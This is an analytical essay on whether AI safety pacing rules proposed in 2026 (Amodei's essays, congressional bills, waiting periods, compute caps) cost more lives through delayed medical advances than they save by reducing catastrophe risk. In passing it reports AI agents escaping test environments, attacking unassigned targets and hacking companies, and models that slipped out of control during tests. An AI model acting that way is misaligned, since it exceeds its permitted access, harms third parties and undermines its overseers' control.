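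Ball's reassurance is less helpful than it sounds because the harm from delay depends on when a cure would otherwise have arrived, not on how the pace of research compares with today's. Suppose that unrestricted AI would have produced a treatment in 2030 and paced AI produces it in 2032. Patients who die in between miss the treatment, even if the research went faster than any in 2026. But most of the signers Ball knew seem to have wanted a temporary slowdown, which can still lead to far fewer deaths than a long pause.

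The letter's critics mostly raised objections other than lives lost to delay. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the first objections, which do not include lost lives: regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and the oddity of asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. Axios put the case against a slowdown in terms of money and rivalry, noting that about 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. One reply that Mowshowitz quotes compared the public to impatient children told on 19 December that they must wait until February to open the presents already under the tree, though people waiting for a cancer treatment have a better reason to be impatient.

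### Cato against a pause

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, came closer to the graveyard argument in August. Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google calling for an AI pause. He cited incidents in which models had slipped out of control during tests, and Stanford researchers' announcement that they had used AI to make new viruses. In *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Londoño (2026) replied that the new viruses were good news. They attack bacteria, and in the laboratory they quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus of the same kind. Doctors might one day use them against infections that no longer respond to drugs. Londoño wrote that a pause would stop such breakthroughs.

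Londoño did not estimate how many people would die because of a pause. He said it would also stop a rise in young people starting businesses, better public services and improvements in farming, but all of these, like the new viruses, came from AI that already existed. While companies paused work on stronger models, scientists and farmers could keep using that AI. They would miss the improvements that stronger models would have brought, and past successes are only indirect evidence of how large those would be. The medical promise of the viruses also does not answer Sanders's worry, since methods for designing a virus that kills bacteria might help someone design one that infects people.

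The test incidents need a different answer, and Londoño gave two. He blamed Anthropic's and Meta's incidents on testers who had accidentally left their models connected to the internet. He took OpenAI's incident more seriously but thought it showed why defenders need the strongest models. He argued that attackers can make up for a weaker model by assigning more people to work with it, so a pause would let them catch up. This argument has some force against a pause that binds only American companies, but less against one that also stops the attackers' models from improving.

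In a column for the Washington Examiner, Londoño also warned that if the Trump administration gave up its light-touch approach now, it would impose still harsher rules when more powerful models arrived. If so, a fair estimate of the harm from delay would have to include the effects of the later rules as well as the first one. But he did not show that a first rule makes later ones more likely, and governments may also impose harsher rules after a disaster that an early rule would have prevented.

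David Sacks, an investor who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, complained the same month that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That answers the fear that rules would cripple the AI business, but an industry can thrive while its customers wait, as drug companies did when beta-blockers were reaching American patients late.

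### Amodei's call for a slowdown

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published on 12 September 2026, opens with the benefits of AI. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he says he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. His father's death is much like those in the invisible graveyard, except that Amodei does not blame a regulator or anyone else for the cure's late arrival. He also accepts a central premise of the argument, writing that "not building the technology deprives humanity of benefits".

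Two developments had nevertheless persuaded him that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. One was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, which he feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The other was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had told them to. Nobody was hurt, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His proposals, which would not halt the training of new models, began with placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

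Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He does not put a number on the reduction, but his forecast of cures can be used to estimate how large it would have to be to justify a slowdown. If curing most major diseases would avert half of all deaths, and the slowdown delayed those cures by two years, about 62 million people would die who would otherwise have lived. To save as many lives in expectation, the slowdown would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who agrees with Amodei both that the cures are close and that more time would greatly reduce a serious risk should probably accept the slowdown, but someone who agrees only that the cures are close should not.

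His main competitors responded favourably, including Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports Altman's view that AI should advance more slowly than it could, and that pacing would be "well worth" its significant costs. The costs he mentioned were those of monitoring models and preparing safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe, and not lives lost to delay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

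### The replies in September and October

Sacks answered Amodei within days in a social media post. *Hey Dario* (2026), a Washington Free Beacon editorial that agrees with him, quotes the post at length. Sacks wrote that Amodei could stop if he wanted to, without anyone's permission and without a suspension of antitrust law that would let AI companies form a cartel. He added that the companies already had commercial reasons for caution, since they would be liable for a damaging cyberattack and their customers dislike unpredictable models. The editorial's own objection, that slowing down together with China would give up America's lead, does not depend on AI saving lives, and neither does Sacks's argument.

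Sacks's point about liability weakens the graveyard argument. If companies would give up some speed for reliability anyway, part of the delay would happen without any new rule. Critics can therefore blame the rule only for deaths caused by the delay it adds.

Some critics criticized Amodei from the opposite direction. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the company leading that race. Others suspected a scheme to shut out smaller competitors. In reply, Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, pointed out that AI company heads had given the same warnings before they had companies to protect. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that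 AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

Alexander's evidence concerns motives, and people with honest motives can still cause deaths by delaying a useful technology. But the survey also bears on the size of the risk that a delay might reduce. If the probability of catastrophe is 10%, a one-year delay breaks even in lives if it removes about a thirteenth of that risk, even assuming AI would otherwise have prevented every death that year. The survey cannot show whether a one-year delay would reduce the risk that much.

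Enthusiasts for AI disagreed among themselves about the slowdown. Rao (2026), *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, defended it on 22 September, and Kumar (2026), *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, opposed it in TIME on 28 September. Rao adapts a soldiers' maxim, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which means that people who rush make mistakes and finish later. If it holds for AI, pacing might bring the cures forward and save lives on both sides of the calculation. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, which gives the maxim a little support, but two weeks is short compared with the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

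### Benefits as a reason to pace and not to pause

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with proposals for legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). He again rejected a full pause, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has "great benefits", and that he believes companies can build it safely (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Amodei thus uses the benefits of AI to argue against a long delay while he campaigns for a short one.

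Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because he does not believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also worries about extinction, found it frustrating that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential, and complained that Amodei asserts a good outcome more than he argues for it.

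A longer delay must reduce the probability of catastrophe by more to be justified. If AI would avert half of all deaths, the reduction needed to break even is less than a tenth of a percentage point for a single 90-day wait and 3.7 points for a ten-year slowdown. Lifland's position therefore depends much more than Amodei's on the danger being large and on the extra years reducing it.

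## How much delay AI safety rules impose

The graveyard argument starts from the claim that a given rule delays AI. Existing safety laws seem to cause little delay, because they mostly require companies to write and publish documents. The most ambitious proposals would delay superintelligence for years. Licences and waiting periods fall in between, and their effect depends largely on whether a company may keep using a new model for its own research.

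### Release, frontier and adoption delays

A rule can cause three kinds of delay. In a release delay, the public waits for a model that a company has already built, which could happen if the model must pass a compulsory safety test. In a frontier delay, the best models improve more slowly, for example because a rule limits the computing power that goes into research. In an adoption delay, hospitals, laboratories and firms start using AI that is already on sale later than they could have. The bias audit that bankrupts Frazier's imaginary cancer-detection startup would cause an adoption delay, as would doubt about who must pay when diagnostic software misses a tumour.

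These three kinds of delay can differ enormously in the number of deaths they cause. Suppose that a new model would save 100,000 more lives a year than its predecessor. Holding it back for six weeks causes about 11,500 deaths, and the loss stops there if the next model still arrives on time. But if all AI development slips by six weeks, which is a frontier delay, every later model is six weeks late. If AI would eventually avert half of all deaths, that slip would cause about 3.6 million deaths. An adoption delay affects only the places and uses that the rule covers, though it can recur with every new product that needs its own approval. People who multiply the days of delay by the number of people who die each day are assuming that every rule causes a frontier delay.

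### Laws that require documents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American example. According to TechBriefly (2025), it requires the leading AI companies to publish documents on how they follow best practices for safety, and gives them a channel for reporting severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. A company has to publish a report on a new model by the time it releases the model, but no official has to read or approve the report first. The law therefore delays a release by at most the time it takes to write the report, and staff can write it while the model is still in testing. California is still deciding how to implement parts of the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those choices to matter well beyond the state.

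New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version would also have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have delayed releases, but the amended law leaves it out.

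Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to document their general-purpose models. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks of a large-scale disaster. The Act does not require any of these companies to get permission before releasing a model.

European users have nevertheless received some AI products late. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU almost four months after the United States and Britain, and Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. But Google had been answering questions from Ireland's privacy regulator, and Apple blamed a competition law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply. Both cases show that European regulation can delay releases by several months, but they don't show how much delay the Act's safety duties cause. Neither delay held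 up AI development itself, since both companies kept improving their models in the meantime.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is roughly 5 to 9% of the system's value. The high-risk category includes much medical software, so these costs affect hospital adoption more than frontier research. They might deter a small supplier with few customers. The figures are forecasts by the Commission, which proposed the law and so had a reason to keep them low.

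### Tests, licences and the bills in Congress

Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release, with the companies' agreement. A test delays the release by its full length if it starts after the company's own checks have finished, and not at all if it runs alongside them.

American practice has moved beyond voluntary testing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a licensing regime requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The government has also restricted models after their release. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. For foreign users, the order created something like the drug lag that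 Wardell measured, except that here Americans were the ones with access.

Three bills before Congress would put federal oversight of frontier AI into law, but none had passed by 4 December 2026. Each would allow the government to block dangerous models and set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations. The bills would cause very different delays.

The FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. The version its sponsors introduced in July, since revised, would have required developers to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit if they had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had $50 million in revenue. For a developer that spent $1 billion, a compliance programme costing $10 million over those three years would take 1% of the budget. According to Rep. Obernolte's office, the sponsors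 said these thresholds would let smaller innovators build technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape". Because the bill relies on documents and audits, it would delay few releases unless the regulator used its power to block a model.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a company needs approval before it can release an advanced model. How long companies would wait depends on how fast the regulator works and what happens when it misses a deadline. Delays could grow, as they did in drug approval, where the average review went from seven months to thirty within five years of the 1962 law. AI models go out of date much faster than drugs, so a thirty-month review would often amount to a ban. But the company could still use the model internally, unless the licence covered that too.

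The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) announced the bill's outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. The outline includes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. A discussion draft followed within two weeks. Hashim and colleagues explain that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit the inputs to their development. It could in effect ban AI research without human oversight.

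SAFE is therefore the only one of the three written to delay frontier AI, but the draft leaves the limits to CAISI, so readers can't tell from it how long the delay would be. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress had passed the draft the day it appeared, those measures would have slowed nothing before mid-2028.

A lighter bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems are conducting AI research on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Tracking alone should cause almost no delay, though the results could lead to rules that cause more.

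### Delays without a legal mandate

The clearest recent release delays came from companies' own decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in internal alignment tests. Reuters reported the decision. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two for a better model, though no new law was involved.

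Anthropic has held back more. It declined to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was too good at finding weaknesses in software, Scientific American reported. By November the company had paused the general release of all new frontier models until it improved its classifiers, the filters that catch attempts at misuse. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some launches slipped as a result.

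Delaying a model's release probably does not slow frontier AI development at all. A company that keeps a model from the public can still use it to write code and run experiments. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The economics blog Noahpinion reports that Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in safety research by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar five to seven days. Withholding a model could even speed up research by freeing chips that would have served customers.

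Delaying a release can slow the development of later models. The company has less revenue to buy chips, and it doesn't learn about faults that customers would find but its own testers miss. These effects probably matter little over a few weeks and more over a year. A short pause in releases can keep a dangerous tool away from criminals, but it also makes patients wait for the model and barely slows progress at the frontier.

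Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true of the company's position in the race, but the delay matters much less to a patient waiting for a cure, since a competitor may produce an equally good model in the meantime. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though he suspects that his model slightly understates the effect.

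Reassigning staff might cause more delay. Constantin reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving over 100 more. These moves could slow the company's progress without postponing any announced date, so the delay would not appear in a count of delayed products.

### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. Its most direct limit on speed is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which The Straits Times took as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with one another.

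A waiting period is nearly the opposite of a release delay. The company may sell the model to a hospital on the first day but may not use it to build the next model until the period ends. The rule is meant to slow the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, gives the simplest estimate of the 14-day rule's effect. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can stop. If no progress happened during each wait, the rule would delay that AI by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

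Progress would continue during a waiting period, though, because researchers would keep using the best model whose wait had ended, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock (2026) account for this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Häggström's method would give 360 days for the 60-day wait. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for.

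Each delay is still at least twice as long as the wait, because a model that takes longer to build also becomes available later for building its successor. Lifland also reports delays to earlier milestones. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

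These results come from the same model, so they do not confirm each other. The model belongs to a group that wants a much longer slowdown, and Lifland calls the estimates highly uncertain. They also assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he describes as generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release a series of modest upgrades and never have to wait. If AI contributes less to AI research than the model assumes, the delay would be even shorter, because the rule blocks only that contribution.

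A short wait matters more if AI contributes more to research. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects that with research fully automated, an improvement that used to take three to six months would take a day or less. A 14-day wait, a minor inconvenience at the pace of 2023, would then be a serious restriction, because it would keep a company's research AI at least fourteen such improvements behind its newest model.

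### Slowdowns of a year or more

The AI Futures Project wants to slow the frontier for much longer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four ways in which the American government could do it:

- a temporary pause, enforced for example by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety research with published results (perhaps 25%)
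- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old, or thereabouts, for AI research
- a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which independent assessors would enforce.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) tentatively rate a cap on research computing as equal to or slightly better than a compulsory deployment lag, such as one of nine months. The cap would leave about 5% of computing power for making models more capable. It would slow research at once, while much of the benefit of a lag would come later. elifland and romeo believe the government could impose some form of slowdown now with little preparation, but that preparing first would make it more effective and less costly.

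*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of runaway AI self-improvement, by about a year. In the paper's example of a somewhat milder limit, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%, more than two and a half times as much as before.

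Some rules that delay frontier AI could also make existing AI cheaper and more plentiful for hospitals and laboratories by freeing computing power. Any lives saved this way would offset some of those lost to the delay, which complicates the graveyard argument. Nobody has estimated how many lives this would save, and extra computing power does not help a hospital that lacks the staff or permission to use it.

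A safety rule might also take computing power from customers without slowing capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its chips among customers, safety research and capabilities research. When extra safety work uses chips that would have served customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, but customers lose some service in the meantime. In Gan's main scenario, taking chips only from customers, mostly early on, reduces the probability of catastrophe almost as much as the best rule tested that also slows capabilities research, with a gap of at most one percentage point. If that is roughly right, a rule could provide some of the safety people want from a slowdown without delaying any future cure, though patients would have somewhat less use of today's AI.

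The American lead over China is much shorter than the many years Lifland wants, so he thinks a slowdown of that length will probably require an international agreement. The short lead also limits how much delay one country can cause. If only American companies slowed down for five years, Chinese companies would probably pass them, and the world would get advanced AI less than five years late. The delay could still be longer than the American lead, because Chinese companies would have less American work to copy or steal.

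In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall. In Parrack's view, the real US advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, not a few months' lead in research, and companies that slowed down would still have the chips.

All these estimates apply to particular mechanisms. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means or how to carry it out, so opponents attack it for things its supporters do not want, and supporters promise benefits it might not bring. Anyone who says that pacing will cause a million deaths has to specify which version of pacing they mean.

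### From days of delay to lives

The table applies the break-even calculation to three lengths of delay, using the same numbers of deaths and people as before. The 14-day and 90-day waits each appear twice, once assuming that AI's benefits are delayed by exactly the length of the wait, and once using a modelled delay. The modelled delay is Gould and Bostock's 37 days for the 14-day wait and the top of Lifland's range for the 90-day wait.

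| Rule | Delay to AI's benefits | Lives lost if AI would avert half of deaths | Break-even risk reduction | Break-even if AI would avert a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 14 days | 1.2 million | 0.014 points | 0.003 points |
| 14-day wait, modelled | 37 days | 3.1 million | 0.038 points | 0.008 points |
| 90-day wait | 90 days | 7.6 million | 0.09 points | 0.02 points |
| 90-day wait, modelled | 5 months | 13 million | 0.16 points | 0.03 points |
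| Five-year slowdown | 5 years | 155 million | 1.9 points | 0.37 points |

If the probability of catastrophe is 10% and AI is expected to avert half of all deaths, the modelled 90-day wait has to remove about a seventieth of the catastrophe risk to save as many lives as are lost by waiting. A five-year slowdown has to remove about a sixth. Both figures allow for the chance that an earlier launch would have killed the people who die during the delay. The longer delay might well remove more risk, but its supporters need much better evidence than supporters of the 90-day wait.

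Even the smallest estimate of lives lost is over a million, for a two-week delay. It assumes that the whole industry follows the rule and that each day of delay in AI delays medicine by a day. Neither assumption holds for Anthropic's experiment, because its competitors have not promised to wait and new treatments still have to go through clinical trials.

### Whether the costs compound

Critics reply that adding up days understates the harm, because a rule also creates legal uncertainty, discourages small companies and leads to stricter rules. The evidence for these effects is uneven.

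Companies can reasonably complain that the current proposals create uncertainty. They cannot plan for a limit on capability growth that an agency has not yet set. Supporters of the July version of the FRONTIER Act promised uniform standards to replace fifty state laws, but none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. A company might therefore need a federal licence and also have to follow several states' rules. Despite this uncertainty, the companies most exposed to these rules have so far kept developing AI. When they have postponed models, they have cited safety rather than doubts about the law.

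The best evidence on small companies comes from privacy law. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied Google's app store after the EU's privacy regulation took effect in 2018. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. A similar fall in medical AI startups would seriously delay adoption, but it would not be recorded as late launches because the missing products would never exist. However, the privacy law applied to small developers too, whereas frontier AI bills mostly exempt companies that spend less than a very large sum. The comparison fits state rules on automated decisions better, since those can affect a startup with ten employees.

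The proposals give some support to the prediction that light rules lead to heavy ones. Amodei would let an agency increase the waiting period "substantially", and Anthropic says that its own 14 days may grow. The legislative record is less clear. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The state then passed the milder SB 53, and New York softened its bill before it became law. The much stronger federal bills came in late 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, and Jacobs cited those incidents when she presented her bill. Similarly, the strict 1962 amendments to American drug law passed only after thalidomide. In both cases, accidents seem to have done more to bring about the stricter rules than the earlier, milder rules did.

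## Medical gains lost to slower AI

The number of lives lost to a year of delay depends mostly on what AI would have done for medicine in that time. The best-known optimistic forecast is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which predicts that AI could compress the progress biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. That period begins once "powerful AI" exists, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, directs laboratory equipment and runs as millions of copies at once. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei thought such AI was likely if progress continued for only another year or two.

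### Why discovery might speed up tenfold

Amodei estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries together account for more than half of its progress. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. If these discoveries depend more on skill than on waiting for experiments, a large supply of skilled AI researchers should produce them much faster.

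Amodei gives three reasons to think that more intelligence would speed up major discoveries in biology. The same few scientists often make several of them. Many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria contain CRISPR sequences, but took another 25 years to realise they could use the system to edit genes. And successful projects often began as afterthoughts with little money. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them in parallel. Amodei guesses that the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold. He is very sceptical that AI could produce a hundred years' progress in one year, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

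His examples are all discoveries that worked, which weakens this evidence. CRISPR looks easy in hindsight, but his list leaves out equally clever ideas that failed after years of experiments. Scientists who make several discoveries may also have better laboratories, not just more skill.

Amodei expects reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infections and prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and he thinks cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more. He argues that human scientists are already on course to eliminate most cancer this century, since death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 87% in a hundred years, and a 95% fall would take nearly 150, so his cancer forecast would require AI to compress somewhat more than a century of progress.

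### From faster research to deaths per year of delay

The break-even calculation multiplied 62 million deaths a year by *s*, the share that AI would eventually avert. A forecast like Amodei's requires one correction. Human researchers keep working while AI is delayed, and if AI makes research *k* times as fast, they cover 1/*k* of the lost ground each year. The loss is therefore about

*lives lost* = 62 million × *s* × (1 − 1/*k*) × *years of delay*.

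If AI speeds up research tenfold and the resulting cures avert half of all deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 28 million preventable deaths. If AI only doubles the speed of research, the figure would be 15.5 million. Most of these deaths would come after the delay, when people are even less likely to connect them with it. If the gains build up steadily over seven and a half years, only about 7% of the deaths would occur in the first year.

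The formula assumes that a delay in discovering a treatment delays patients' access to it by the same amount. It also depends on *s*, for which there is so far only indirect evidence.

### The Swedish mammography trial

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, names breast screening and colonoscopy as the two fields where evidence from randomised trials that AI improves medical care is strongest.

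*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each X-ray, as is standard. In the other group, software assigned each X-ray to one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. In both groups, 1.5% of healthy women received false alarms, and the radiologists had less work with AI.

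Finding more cancers saves lives only if some of the extra ones would have become dangerous. The improvement in detection was in invasive cancers, which is encouraging, but the trial did not measure deaths. Its main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did meet its goal of showing that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure.

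Suppose, as a generous upper estimate, that AI screening cut breast cancer deaths everywhere by 12%. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, an article on AI in breast imaging, puts those deaths at about 700,000 a year, so the cut would save 84,000 lives. The true number must be much lower, because many women who die of breast cancer never had access to screening. Even 84,000 is 0.14% of all deaths, far below the half or the tenth in the earlier tables.

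A rule that delayed this software for a year could still have led to thousands of deaths without reducing the risk of extinction. That is a good reason to exempt medical software from rules meant to prevent catastrophe, but it has little bearing on a frontier pause, because the software is not a frontier model. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies it as Transpara, a neural network built to read mammograms. The trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021, two years before the pause letter, and its main result appeared in January 2026, so this evidence took almost five years to gather even though software needs no factory or dosing studies.

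### Drugs designed with AI

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. In two large trials, 69 to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. In a direct comparison reported by Campbell (2026) in *EADV 2026*, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 36.5% of patients, while deucravacitinib, an existing drug that works in the same way, did so in 13.9%. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

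Whether this counts as an AI drug is debatable. Nimbus Therapeutics, which found the compound in 2020, used machine learning and physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and its head of research says he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug". Psoriasis is also rarely fatal, so approval would help many patients but prevent few deaths.

Rentosertib is a better test. It is a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes the work, which took roughly 18 months from identifying the protein to having a compound ready for the last tests before human trials. After safety tests in healthy volunteers, the company gave the drug to patients in China.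 BiopharmaTrend reports that 71 patients at 22 sites received one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

That result comes from four groups of about 18 patients each, and 12 weeks is too short to tell whether the drug prolongs life. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* also lists rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium. A larger trial, which began dosing in September 2026, will treat about 320 patients for a year. Its main results are due in October 2029, so the trial will take about twice as long as it took to find the drug.

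Other AI drugs have done less well. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a Verge Genomics candidate for the nerve disease ALS that never got past an early trial. IntuitionLabs lists several more failures, including a compound that the company Schrödinger dropped in 2025 after the treatment killed two patients.

IntuitionLabs also cites a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group, which found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, the first trials in people. The FDA's figure for drugs in general is about 70%. In phase 2, which gives the first real indication of whether a drug works, only about 40% of the AI molecules succeeded, much like other drugs. If success rates in later phases are also unchanged, the improvement in phase 1 would let roughly a fifth more of the drugs entering trials reach patients, which is useful but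 far short of a tenfold speed-up. AI seems to have become good at designing safe molecules, but it has not yet been shown to improve on people's understanding of disease.

Amodei can fairly reply that the drugs now in late trials come from tools that did one or two steps of the work, whereas his forecast is about an AI that does nearly everything a biologist does. He says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that he means the narrower kind of tool.

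General-purpose models have produced little evidence in medicine so far. Dogum, who edits a trade publication on drug discovery, notes in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that Anthropic and OpenAI both entered biotechnology during the year and that the drug-design company Isomorphic raised $5 billion. These are signs of what investors expect. The AI-made viruses that Londoño welcomed are an actual result, but they have killed bacteria only in the laboratory and would still need to go through trials, as rentosertib is doing now. Dogum wants AI to cure most diseases within ten years but writes that "it's just not going to happen."

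### The bottleneck objection

People who doubt that faster AI would soon save many lives point to the steps that follow a discovery. Laboratory work on cells takes days or weeks, and animal studies take months. Phase 1 trials then take several months, phase 2 up to two years and phase 3 one to four years, and then a regulator reviews the results. Amodei says treatments usually spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline in both America and Europe. Companies then have to manufacture the treatment, and health systems have to pay for it and get it to patients.

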